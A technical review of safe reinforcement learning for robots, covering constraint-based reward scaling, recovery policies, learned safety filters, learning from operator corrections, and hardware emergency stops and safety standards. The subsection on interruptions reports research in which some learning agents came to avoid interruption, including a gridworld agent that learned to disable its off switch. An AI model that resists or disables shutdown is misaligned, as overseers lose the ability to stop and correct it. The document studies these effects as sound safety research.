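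Under the exponential rule, a run with a total violation of G survives with probability exp(−λG), which is close to zero for any large G, so a bad run and a disastrous one are almost equally likely to be terminated. Suppose λ is 0.2, and 90% of runs are clean while the rest have a total violation of 50. The overall survival probability is about 90%. If the total violation in the bad runs rises to 5,000, the survival probability hardly changes, but the average total violation rises from 5 to 500. Milosevic and colleagues give a formal two-state, two-action counterexample in which the survival probability stays the same while the expected total violation grows without bound.

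The two measures do agree when the total violation follows an exponential distribution, in which small totals are common and large ones increasingly rare. In that case, with λ at 0.2, a budget of 5 corresponds to a survival probability of 50%. The team used this condition to judge where their method should work among eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated problems that limit the total violation.

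Both algorithms greatly reduced violations across the eight tasks compared with unconstrained training, and kept competitive rewards. The distribution came closest to the ideal for two running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, but didn't fit CarButton, where a simulated car has to press buttons while avoiding obstacles. On that task, versions of one algorithm with a fixed λ either exceeded the cost limit or earned very little reward.

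The results on PointGoal, a navigation task, were less clear. Neither algorithm met the limit of 25 after a million steps, but one averaged 23.3 after three million. Its spread was 11.4, so some of its training runs probably still exceeded the limit. When the limit applies to a running total, such as wear on a gearbox, a cumulative constraint is the safer choice.

### Acting before the limit

CaT has no effect until the robot breaks a limit. Panchal and colleagues consider this too late for a real robot, and their method, DeCap, starts removing reward at 70% of the limit. Let x be the measured quantity divided by its limit, and let u = (x − 0.7) / 0.3. Between 70% and 100% of the limit,

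δ = p × (1 − (1 − u)²)

δ rises from zero to p at the limit, then climbs towards 1 as the violation grows, so p is no longer the maximum. Unlike the logarithmic barrier in IPO, the formula never becomes infinite, and an untrained policy can start beyond the limit.

For a humanoid's arm joint with a speed limit of 1.5 radians per second and a p of 50%, δ is already 37.5% at 1.275 radians per second. DeCap also gives the arms much tighter limits than the legs. The arms may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared, while the limit for the legs is 600 because the legs have to react to uneven ground.

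The team ran the finished policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and compared DeCap with CaT and with a policy trained using smoothness penalties. DeCap's arm commands changed at an average of 0.10 radians per second, against 0.27 for CaT and 0.25 for the policy trained with penalties. Arm acceleration was 1.75 radians per second squared, less than half that of either alternative. The legs improved only slightly. On indoor carpet, a sensor on the head measured about half as much rotation with DeCap as with CaT (0.28 against 0.54 radians per second), but on gravel the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

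CaT was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the team gave it the loose leg limits for the whole body. The hardware results therefore combine the effects of tighter arm limits and earlier action. Their simulations separate the two:

| Version | Arm command rate (rad/s) | Arm acceleration (rad/s²) | Leg command rate (rad/s) | Leg acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaT with loose limits everywhere | 1.63 | 7.19 | 6.70 | 25.8 |
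| Separate limits, no early action | 0.83 | 4.00 | 5.99 | 17.1 |
| Separate limits and early action | 0.65 | 3.80 | 5.02 | 14.1 |

The separate limits produced most of the improvement in the arms. Acting early accounted for over half of the drop in the legs' command rate.

DeCap is sensitive to its starting point. When Panchal and colleagues moved it from 70% to 90% of the limit, the share of steps on which the arms exceeded their acceleration limit rose from 0.10% to 0.16%. At 50%, training collapsed and the share rose to 3.5%. An early start can also prevent useful behaviour. If DeCap were applied to the carriage's position with a p of 25%, it would begin at 0.56 m. Holding a safe target at 0.75 m would then give a δ of 24% on every step and reduce the carriage's value there from 100 to about 4. The method suits quantities that are normally well below their limits, such as joint acceleration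 in an arm with an undemanding task.

### One scale for a task with several phases

CaT's scale depends on the largest violations anywhere in the task. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can disable a limit. In its simulation, a spacecraft approaches a tumbling piece of debris, grips it between two arms and stops it spinning. The spacecraft has to move at about 0.1 m/s during the approach, but should drift at no more than 0.01 m/s during the grip.

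If the 0.01 m/s limit applies throughout, the robot exceeds it by about 0.09 m/s on every approach, and that excess sets the scale. An excess of 0.01 m/s during the grip is then only 11% of the scale. With a cap of 25%, δ is about 0.03, so the limit has little effect during the grip, where it is needed.

They solve this by using two limits. A loose one of 0.08 m/s always applies, and a tight one of 0.01 m/s applies only while the arms are touching the debris. The tight limit has its own scale, which the approach no longer affects, so the same excess during the grip gives a δ of about 0.5. The separate scale makes δ about nine times larger, and raising the cap from 25% to 50% doubles it again.

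They also switch off the limits on the debris's own motion until contact. Before then, the debris spins far faster than the limit allows, and the spacecraft cannot slow it. Because CaT takes the highest value across all limits, this one violation could outweigh the others and remove much of the reward from the first step.

With the separate limits, the spacecraft completed the task in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. Success fell to 23.8% when the researchers used a single limit that changed from 0.08 to 0.01 m/s on contact but kept one scale. The spacecraft still gripped the debris every time but usually couldn't bring it to rest.

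This supports the explanation but does not confirm the size of the effect. The single limit was already loose during the approach, so violations there should have been much smaller than 0.09 m/s. The results also seem to come from one trained policy per version, and training runs can differ greatly by chance.

The same problem could arise on any robot whose normal speed or force varies between phases, such as an arm that moves quickly across a table and then inserts a delicate part. An engineer can check for it by comparing a typical violation in the delicate phase with the scale for that limit.

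### Violations that remain worthwhile

With any of these changes, a robot can still gain by violating a limit. In the running example, staying close to the end of the rail earns the carriage 1.2 per step instead of 1, but it crosses the threshold on 1% of steps. Under CaT's formula, the cautious run is worth 99. If each crossing removes 5% of the remaining reward, the close run is worth about 113, so training will favor it. If each crossing removes 25%, the close run is worth about 95, so training will favor the cautious run. The break-even share is about 20%. Adding a constant 1 to every reward halves it to about 10%, because the robot then has twice as much to lose while the gain from staying close is unchanged.

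*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* argues that the best policy will normally accept some violations of a soft limit when they help with the task, because a small violation removes only a small share of future reward. It treats soft limits as strong preferences and expects the method to produce a steady rate of violations.

According to the same analysis, a hard limit leaves no room for this trade-off. That is true when the policy could foresee the violation and would lose all remaining reward, but rare accidents can still be worth risking, as with ordinary termination.

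Negative rewards create another incentive to break limits. CaT multiplies the whole reward, including any penalties, by 1 − δ. Suppose a robot loses 0.4 per step for using too much power. Breaking a torque limit with a δ of 50% cuts that loss to 0.2, and a δ of 100% removes it. High torque uses more power, so the penalty is weakest when it is most needed. Keeping the total reward positive doesn't fully solve this, which is why the lunar study makes every term non-negative.

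The problem isn't always serious in practice. Panchal and colleagues kept at least five negative terms and still trained a working humanoid. Their formula also reduces only the rewards after the current step, so the immediate penalty applies in full.

The lunar robot, a simulated four-legged machine with an arm on its back, still violated its soft limits, which had a cap that rose to 25%. The table gives the share of time it spent beyond four of these limits, averaged over 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy ground.

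| Soft limit | With all limits | Without soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Leg joints far from their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed above 0.25 m/s | 11.58% | 22.66% |

The robot never broke any of the hard limits, which covered falls, excessive foot forces and contact with anything but the feet. With no violations in 5,000 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about one episode in 1,700, at the 95% confidence level. The percentages also don't show how far the robot exceeded the other limits.

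The high figure for body speed follows from the task. Targets could be up to 2.5 m away, so a robot would have to move at the 0.25 m/s limit for the whole ten-second episode to reach the furthest ones without breaking it. Raising the cap would probably make the robot give up on those targets, whereas a longer episode would give it time to reach them at a permitted speed.

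## Overriding the learner before it reaches a limit

An override is software between the policy and the motors that checks each proposed action and can replace it before the robot carries it out, which a penalty or a termination does not do.

Suppose the carriage is 0.90 m from the centre and its motor accepts speed commands. By the stopping formula, it can still stop in time from at most about 0.69 m/s, but the policy outputs 1 m/s. A *recovery policy* would take over and drive the carriage back towards the centre. A *safety filter* would send 0.69 m/s, the nearest safe command, and leave the policy in control. A human operator could also take over, but someone who needs half a second to react to a carriage at top speed would have to start reacting before it was 0.32 m from the centre. People can therefore supervise slow manipulation this way, but not fast motion near a hard limit. All three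 overrides need a working computer, so robots also have stops that work without one.

### A recovery policy and its trigger

On the Unitree A1, Yang and colleagues used a recovery controller that took over whenever the robot entered a *trigger set*, the states outside the height, tilt and speed limits they had tuned on the robot. The controller then placed the feet 63% wider apart than normal. The team had also trained a recovery policy in simulation, but a conventional controller worked better on the hardware, possibly because it had fewer parameters to get wrong.

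The override also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy. If it returns control as soon as the robot leaves the trigger set, the policy may take the robot straight back in. In simulation, the program therefore used an approximate model of the robot to predict the next few steps under the learned policy, and returned control only if every predicted step stayed outside the trigger set. The table shows the effect on a robot learning to walk with its left and right feet close together, over about 13,600 episodes.

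| Look-ahead | Falls | Uses of recovery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 551 | 106,000 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 s | 335 | 116,000 | 1,575 |
| 0.24 s | 299 | 157,000 | 1,506 |
| 0.32 s | 204 | 194,000 | 1,433 |

The longest look-ahead prevented more than 60% of the falls, and the drop in reward was smaller than the variation between runs. Tightening the trigger limits on the same task had cut the reward by more than half and reduced falls much less. In this case, improving the rule for handing control back worked better than taking over earlier. But the A1 could not compute the predictions fast enough, so on hardware each recovery lasted one second.

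For every step under recovery, the algorithm subtracted 1 from the reward. The robot learned three tasks:

| Task | Training data | Falls | Steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 min | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy than its standard trot |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at first | Feet 41% closer together |
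| Balancing on two diagonal legs | 28 min | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four hops in a row |

The first two results are impressive because the robot learned both gaits from scratch and nobody had to pick it up. The third is weaker because the policy had already trained in simulation and recovery still controlled two thirds of the steps at the end. The hardware record is therefore little evidence of how the policy would perform without recovery.

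The team also tried Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a learned estimate of danger triggers the takeover. In the first batch of narrow-gait training, neither method let the robot fall, but Recovery RL took control on 75.6% of steps, compared with 6.8% for the team's own method. Its danger estimate was trained in simulation with a policy meant to make the robot fall, so it greatly overestimated the risk of ordinary walking. The methods without a recovery policy could not complete ten episodes on the robot without a fall.

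Recovery can also fail by starting too late for the legs to spread, as happened in the two-leg task with looser trigger limits. Switching to or from recovery can also destabilize the robot. A simulated robot learning to pace (moving both legs on one side together) fell in 9.5% of episodes, which the team attributes to the sudden change between pacing and the recovery gait.

### Filters and safety critics

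A filter for the carriage can use the stopping formula, but no such formula exists for a humanoid with 29 joints. A learned filter uses a *safety critic* instead. An ordinary critic estimates the sum of future rewards, while a safety critic estimates the worst moment still to come. Let h(s) measure harm in state s, negative inside the limit and positive beyond it. The safety critic then learns

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

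where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action taken there. Q is the greatest harm the robot will reach if it takes action a now and then does everything possible to avoid harm. For the carriage, h could be its distance from the centre minus 1 m. At 0.90 m and 1 m/s, h is −0.10, which looks safe. But even with full braking the carriage would need to travel to 1.085 m, so Q is at least +0.085 for every action.

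The filter accepts a proposed action if Q is below a threshold, usually set a little under zero to allow for errors in the critic. If the filter rejects the proposal, it needs a *fallback action*, which comes from a second policy trained to make Q as low as possible. The simplest filter switches to the fallback. A gentler one searches between the proposal and the fallback for the acceptable action closest to the proposal.

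*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared both with a third design on a simulated robot hand that had to move a rubber duck into a series of positions.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals that ended in a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Switch to the fallback | 79.3% | 8.2% |
| Closest acceptable action | 82.0% | 4.8% |
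| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% |

The learned correction uses a network to add a small change to each action, without a search or a threshold. The network receives a reward of up to 1 for each step in which the hand keeps hold of the object, and less if the change is large. The reward is never negative, so the network cannot increase its total reward by dropping the object early.

On a real hand with four objects, this filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, while the success rate fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. When the policy had only a wrist camera to locate the object, drops fell from 88 to 46. The filter receives no information about the goal, so it also corrects risky movements that the task requires. But training the filter on top of a finished policy took only about four hours, whereas retraining the policy to be more careful would have taken at least 28.

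### Training the policy through the filter

If a filter is added only after training, the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter won't allow. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the filter on while the policy trains. The policy is rewarded only for the task, and it adapts to what the filter lets through. The filter is a network trained to change each action as little as possible while satisfying the safety critic. If no action satisfies the critic, the same training makes the filter choose one close to the least harmful, so it needs no separate emergency mode.

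FAITH was tested on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid near zones that represented people. An episode counted as safe if no part of the robot entered a zone, even if the robot fell over. In one test the robot walked on command, and in the other it also received a push at the start. The table includes a simpler hand-built filter that treats the robot as a point able to change its velocity instantly. Its results are for the setting that came closest to FAITH in each test.

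| Test | Filter | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Walking | Hand-built | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Walking | FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Push | None | 21.53% | 123 |
| Push | Hand-built | 84.52% | 116 |
| Push | FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

Most of the gain comes from having any filter at all, partly because nothing led the unfiltered policy to avoid the zones. Of 4,096 walking episodes, about 2 were unsafe with FAITH and about 12 with the hand-built filter. The difference between the two filters in the push test is small enough to be due to chance, and FAITH got much less return there because it let the robot fall to keep it out of the zones.

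Smaller experiments isolated the effect of training through the filter. A simulated car that had to drive in circles within a boundary got a return of 19.2 when its policy trained with the filter on, and 9.0 when the filter corrected its actions only after training. The share of safe episodes was 100% with the filter on during training and 98.4% with it added afterwards. In theory, if a filter blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one, the best policy found by training through it gets as high a return as the best safe policy. FAITH's learned filter only approximates such a filter.

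Designers must still choose a penalty weight, but they now use it to train the filter, where it sets how heavily an unsafe action counts relative to a large correction. On a task much like the carriage, with a point moving along a line, reducing that weight to a quarter of its value cut the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for a game in which a four-legged robot tries to get past an opponent. They first trained the filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the policy with the filter in place. This policy had the highest win rate of nine methods in simulation. In trials against a person, a policy trained with early termination instead of the filter left the field while turning and fell while chasing.

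Zhang and colleagues also ran FAITH on a real G1 standing near boxes that represented a person. The robot regained its balance after a light push without touching the boxes, but after a hard push it gave up its balance and fell away from them, landing on its legs and torso. The filter determined the direction of the fall, while the task reward protected the head and hands by penalising contact forces there most heavily. These were demonstrations with no count of successes and failures, and the laser scanner that located the boxes updated only ten times a second. A safety critic is also limited by its training data, which matters when the robot or its surroundings change.

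### Recording the proposed or the executed action

An override makes the robot execute a different action from the one the policy proposed. The program must store one or the other with the reward.

Storing the proposed action makes the filter part of the robot's environment. A command of 1 m/s at 0.90 m produces 0.69 m/s, as if that were the motor's limit. This keeps the data consistent and works with standard algorithms. But commands of 0.7, 0.8 and 1 m/s all produce the same motion and the same reward, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls *action aliasing*. The critic's estimates are flat across that range, so they give no signal for moving the policy back towards commands that the filter would accept.

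A penalty proportional to the correction removes the tie, because a command of 1 m/s is then penalized more than one of 0.7 m/s. A fixed penalty, like the 1 per step on the A1, discourages overrides but doesn't show which of two rejected commands was closer to acceptable. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including some on a real quadrotor, in which proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones or none. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter on a cart balancing a pole. Without a penalty, 4 of 10 training runs stalled from the start, and none did with one.

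Storing the executed action gives the critic accurate data about the physics, since 0.69 m/s produced the recorded motion. But the critic gets no data on 1 m/s at that position, because the filter never lets it through. If the critic overestimates the value of 1 m/s, the policy will keep proposing it. In the same cart-and-pole test, one run in ten stalled with this method even with the penalty, though that is too few to show a real difference from none.

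The policy needs to learn to avoid overrides only if the safety filter will be removed after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy can become dependent on its filter and perform badly without it, but that this does no harm if the filter stays on. FAITH keeps its filter and does not penalize corrections. A team that plans to remove the filter should penalize corrections during training, and test the policy in simulation without the filter before removing it.

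### Interruptions that should not affect learning

Some interruptions, such as the halt to move a cable, have nothing to do with the policy, and it should not learn to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns no more than 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted the opposite.

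Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the robot's surroundings. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if its policy, after enough training, acts as it should in a world where nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an algorithm achieves this depends on how it values the next state:

- *Q-learning* uses the value of the best next action, even if the robot does something else. An interruption doesn't change that value, so Q-learning is safely interruptible.
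- *Sarsa* uses the action the robot actually takes next, including one forced by an interruption. States where interruptions are common therefore lose value, and the policy avoids them.
- *Safe Sarsa*, their modified version, draws the next action from the learner's own policy, which removes the bias.

In a counterexample for Sarsa, the best behaviour is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if interruptions occur at least half the time. Sarsa therefore learns a behaviour worth 1.8 that avoids interruptions.

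The proofs rely on assumptions that don't hold for real robots. The robot must have a finite number of states, be able to get from any state to any other, and try every action in every state infinitely often. A crash violates the second condition, and no robot can meet the third. Infinite exploration also means that an interruption can't be certain to work. In one schedule from the proofs, the probability that the robot obeys the stop button rises as 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. After a million steps, or about five and a half hours for the carriage, the robot would still ignore one press in 14. That is too unreliable for a safety stop, so the result is better treated as advice on computing the critic's target than as a guarantee for hardware.

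Orseau and Armstrong suspected that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether it learns about the policy it is running or about another one. They left open what happens with methods that search directly for high-scoring policies. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the response depends on the quantity the algorithm optimises. A version of Sarsa that learns about its own policy still ignored interruptions, as Q-learning did, whereas direct search for the highest total reward took them fully into account. In a small simulated grid with an off switch, Q-learning left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and direct search learned to disable it.

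A learning algorithm that ignores interruptions could also overlook damage to a real robot's motors. In a second grid, the robot could pick up a small reward that made its later movements erratic. The robot trained with Q-learning took the reward, because the algorithm ignored the erratic movements as it did interruptions. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning does account for a modification if the program records the action chosen before it. The designer can therefore decide which action to record for each kind of override. If the policy caused the override, as when the A1 tipped too far, the program can store the proposed action and add a penalty. If the cause was unrelated to the policy, it can store the executed action and omit the penalty.

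### Learning from an operator's corrections

When an operator takes over and steers, the robot also gets an example of what to do instead. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores both the operator's action and the policy's action that it replaced. The critic learns from the operator's action, which the robot executed, while a separate term pulls the policy towards that action and away from the overruled one. The strength of the pull depends on how much better the critic rates the operator's action than the policy's current one, so old corrections lose influence as the policy improves.

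A Franka arm was trained on three tasks with an operator using a 3D mouse, then tested without the operator's help. The table compares the method with two others that learn from interventions. HIL-SERL mainly adds the operator's corrections to the critic's training data, and SiLRI also trains the policy to imitate them.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
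| Pushing a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

Only the ball task shows a clear advantage over SiLRI. In a further test on the sandbag task, the operator stopped guiding the arm towards the goal and only moved it out of danger, as most safety overrides do. Success fell from 66% to 30% with SiLRI and from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL. Corrections made for safety are poor examples of how to do the task, because a robot that imitates them learns to retreat. The operator intervened less often as training went on, although Mo and colleagues show this only as curves.

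In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), software does most of the operator's work. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning chooses among the learned policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a scripted plan based on the positions of the objects. A person steps in only for safety. The table gives averages over five tasks on a UR7e arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

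| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL recovers using a single demonstration. UniIntervene is an earlier version whose recovery behaviour stays fixed during training. Software or a person overrode the policy on 56.04% of all training steps, so the total amount of intervention was much higher than 0.77%. With HIL-SERL, the human operator overrode the policy about as often.

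A policy that gets this much help can appear better than it is, so the program regularly withholds help for a while and measures how far the policy gets alone. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success without help rose from zero to 88%. Without the scripted plan, success was zero on both tasks where the team tried this. The method therefore suits tasks that an engineer can already partly program.

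Neither team measured collisions or excessive forces, so their intervention rates show how much help the robot needed but not how often it crossed a limit. With UniIntervene++, most of the remaining human takeovers happened early in training, when the unskilled policy could still move the arm into unsafe states.

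## Emergency stops and other hardware fail-safes

A recovery policy or safety filter works only while the computer running it works. If the program freezes, the carriage may keep moving at the last commanded speed, and the frozen filter can't slow it. Hardware fail-safes cover such faults. The simplest have no electronics, while more capable ones need more parts to keep working during a fault.

### Protection that is always in place

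An end stop limits position, and it works with the power off. Its drawback is that it stops the carriage over a very short distance. The average force of the impact is

F = m·v² / (2s)

where m is the mass, v the speed and s the distance over which the carriage comes to rest. Suppose the carriage weighs 5 kg, another illustrative value. At 1 m/s, a steel end stop that gives by 1 mm exerts an average of 2,500 N. A rubber pad that compresses by 2 cm reduces this to 125 N. The pad takes up little of the rail. A carriage that crosses the 0.80 m threshold at full speed normally comes to rest at 0.985 m, so it would touch a pad with its face at 0.98 m at only 0.2 m/s. Neither the pad nor the end stop limits the speed anywhere else, and a hand caught between them and the carriage takes the force.

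Soft joints limit the force of contact along the whole path. In a *series elastic* joint, a spring sits between the motor and the limb, so the limb can give way before any controller reacts. Low controller gains have a similar effect without a spring. A simple position controller pushes with a force

F = K × (target − position)

where K is the gain. If an obstacle blocks the carriage 10 cm short of its target, a gain of 1,000 N/m produces 100 N and a gain of 200 N/m produces 20 N. This works only while the target stays close, because a policy that sets the target 50 cm beyond the obstacle gets its 100 N back. A low gain also makes the carriage less accurate, since 2 N of friction can hold it 1 cm from its target, and it does nothing about the energy the carriage already has when it hits something. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121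 studies, lists such compliance among the main research trends in physical safety, together with collision avoidance and control that tolerates faults.

A current limit in the drive (the electronics that power the motor) caps the motor's torque whatever the policy commands, because an electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. This protection depends on the drive and its current sensor working. It doesn't limit speed, because even a small force can produce a high speed if it acts for long enough. With a cap equivalent to 20 N, the 5 kg carriage can still reach 1 m/s from rest within 12.5 cm.

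If the motor also brakes the carriage, the same cap limits the braking force. Halving the cap to 10 N halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², and a carriage that crosses 0.80 m at full speed then hits the end stop at about 0.66 m/s. An engineer who lowers the current limit to make the robot gentler therefore has to widen the margin.

For a legged robot, a rope from a frame or ceiling limits how far it can fall, like the slack ropes on the B1 in the ROGER trials. The anchor must withstand more than the robot's weight. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give 66 kg as the average weight of current humanoids. If such a robot drops 10 cm before the rope tightens and the rope stretches by 5 cm, the robot pulls on the anchor with an average force of three times its weight, about 1,900 N. A shorter rope reduces the drop, but a taut one carries part of the weight,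 so the policy learns to walk with support it will later lose. The rope doesn't stop the legs and arms from hitting each other, the frame or a person standing too close.

### Stops triggered by a clock, a sensor or a person

A *watchdog timer* is a countdown that the control program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program doesn't reset it in time, the watchdog triggers a stop. This limits how long the robot can act on an old command. The watchdog needs its own clock and a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the program. It cannot detect bad commands from a program that still resets it on time.

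The watchdog's timeout uses up part of the safety margin. With a threshold at 0.80 m, a carriage that crosses it at full speed has to start braking within 75 ms to avoid hitting the end stop. If the program freezes at the moment of crossing and the watchdog waits 100 ms, the carriage hits the end stop at about 0.45 m/s, even if the brakes take hold as soon as the timeout ends.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a watchdog on a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 m cell. A safety controller beside the cell exchanged radio messages with the robot, which was to stop and stand still if the messages ceased for up to 192 ms. The researchers broke the link in four ways, including switching off the radio access point, and tested each three times. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill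 in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

A *protective stop* starts when a sensor detects a person or an obstacle. The sensor might be a pressure-sensitive mat, a laser scanner or a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening. It protects people entering the area but not the robot's own gearbox, and it needs enough distance for the robot to stop before the person arrives. The standard ISO 13855 sets that distance as

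S = K·T + C

Here K is the person's assumed approach speed, 1.6 m/s for walking, and T is the time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it. The carriage takes 0.06 s to react and 0.25 s to brake from full speed, so the curtain must be at least 0.5 m plus C away.

The humanoid needs much more room. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of up to a second and give a worst-case total of about 1.1 s, including a radio delay of 39 ms. If the link fails just as somebody steps in, the watchdog can take 192 ms instead, which raises the total to about 1.27 s. A walking person covers 2.0 m in that time, which is more than the width of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds to the distance needed.

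An *emergency stop* depends on somebody pressing a button. It can deal with faults that no sensor was installed to detect, but only if a person notices them and reaches the button in time. A person is too slow to stop a fast carriage near the end of its rail. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a manual page for its robot arms, tells users to treat the emergency stop as "a complementary protective measure, not as a safeguard". The main protection has to come from the layout, the limits and the automatic stops.

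Pressing an emergency stop button can itself create a hazard. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for the RBQ, a legged robot, warns that repeated unnecessary stops can add risk because the robot loses controlled stability. It also tells users to allow a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes.

### What happens after the trigger

The electrical standard for machinery, EN 60204-1, defines three *stop categories* according to what happens to the power:

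- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately.
- **Category 1** brakes the machine under power and removes the power once it has stopped.
- **Category 2** brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on.

Motor drives have matching functions. *Safe torque off* (STO) prevents the drive from producing torque, but its electronics can stay on. *Safe stop 1* (SS1) brakes the motor and then applies STO, and *safe stop 2* (SS2) brakes the motor and then holds it in position. Doosan Robotics sets the emergency stop on its arms to SS1 by default and also allows STO. A protective stop on these arms can also use SS2, which lets the arm resume work without powering up its motors again.

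STO does not brake anything. Suppose friction slows the coasting carriage by 0.5 m/s². From 1 m/s, it travels

1 × 0.06 + 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1.06 m

which is more than half the rail. The table compares the categories for a carriage that crosses 0.80 m at full speed, with the usual reaction delay of 60 ms.

| Stop | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0, coasting | 1.06 m | Hits the end stop at 0.93 m/s |
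| Category 0, with a spring-applied brake | 0.185 m | Stops at 0.985 m, power off |
| Category 1 | 0.185 m | Stops at 0.985 m, then power off |
| Category 2 | 0.185 m | Stops at 0.985 m, motor holds position |

For the carriage to coast to a halt before the end stop, the emergency stop would have to trigger 6 cm before the centre of the rail, so that the power went off at the centre. On a rail that slopes downwards by more than about 3 degrees, the carriage would never coast to a halt, because gravity would outweigh friction. An arm without brakes has the same problem if the power goes off while it is holding up a load.

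A spring-applied brake solves this for both machines. Springs press the brake closed and an electromagnet holds it open, so the brake engages when power is lost. The table assumes that it brakes as hard as the motor does. The brake wears with use, and a worn brake takes longer to stop the machine, without any warning from the control program.

A Category 1 stop needs no extra brake, but it relies on the motor, drive and position sensor all working during the stop. Some drives therefore run a timer and cut the torque after a fixed period, whether or not the machine has stopped. On the carriage, a timer set to 0.4 s would allow a normal stop to finish. But if braking failed completely, the carriage would cover the remaining 0.2 m in 0.2 s, before the timer ran out, leaving the rubber pad as the only protection.

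### Independence and failure rates

A fail-safe is independent of the learned policy if neither the policy's commands nor any fault that affects the policy can prevent it from acting. A check that runs as a separate program can still fail this test if it uses the same sensor as the policy. Suppose the carriage's encoder slips by 5 cm and reads 0.80 m when the carriage is at 0.85 m. The policy and the software threshold both use the wrong position, so braking starts late and the carriage hits the end stop at about 0.53 m/s. A mechanical switch on the rail at 0.80 m, wired directly to a drive that can brake, would have triggered in the right place.

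Ding and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their G1. Its laser scanner could stop the robot near obstacles, but they left this function out of their safety case because they had not established its independence or its failure rate.

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 rates reliability by *performance level*, from a to e. The level depends mainly on the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that would prevent the stop from working when needed. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e, the strictest, requires fewer than one per ten million hours. The table gives two published values for a robot arm and one for Siemens's example of a standard emergency-stop circuit.

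| Stop function | Dangerous failures per hour | Level | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doosan emergency stop | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 35 million hours |
| Doosan protective stop | 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 5.6 million hours |
| Siemens example circuit | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | e | 136 million hours |

An arm would run for about 4,000 years, on average, before its emergency stop failed dangerously. A fleet of 10,000 arms running day and night would have two or three such failures a year. A failure leads to an accident only if somebody needs the stop before anyone finds the fault.

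Engineers calculate these rates from component data and the circuit design, because the failures are too rare to measure by pressing a button repeatedly. In the Siemens example, two *contactors* (heavy-duty switches) can each cut the motor power alone, so the stop still works if one of them sticks. The circuit checks itself and should detect at least 99% of dangerous faults. One version of the calculation also assumes that 10% of failures have a common cause that disables both channels. The contactors contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour to the total, and the button and the safety controller contribute the rest.

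The policy can still affect the calculated failure rate indirectly. Contactors wear out with use, so the calculation depends on how often they switch. A policy that triggers the stop every few minutes can make them switch far more often than the engineer assumed.

A performance level also rates only how reliably the stop function operates. A level e circuit that cuts the carriage's power at 0.80 m will operate almost every time, but the carriage will still hit the end stop at 0.93 m/s.

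### Robots that fall when the power goes off

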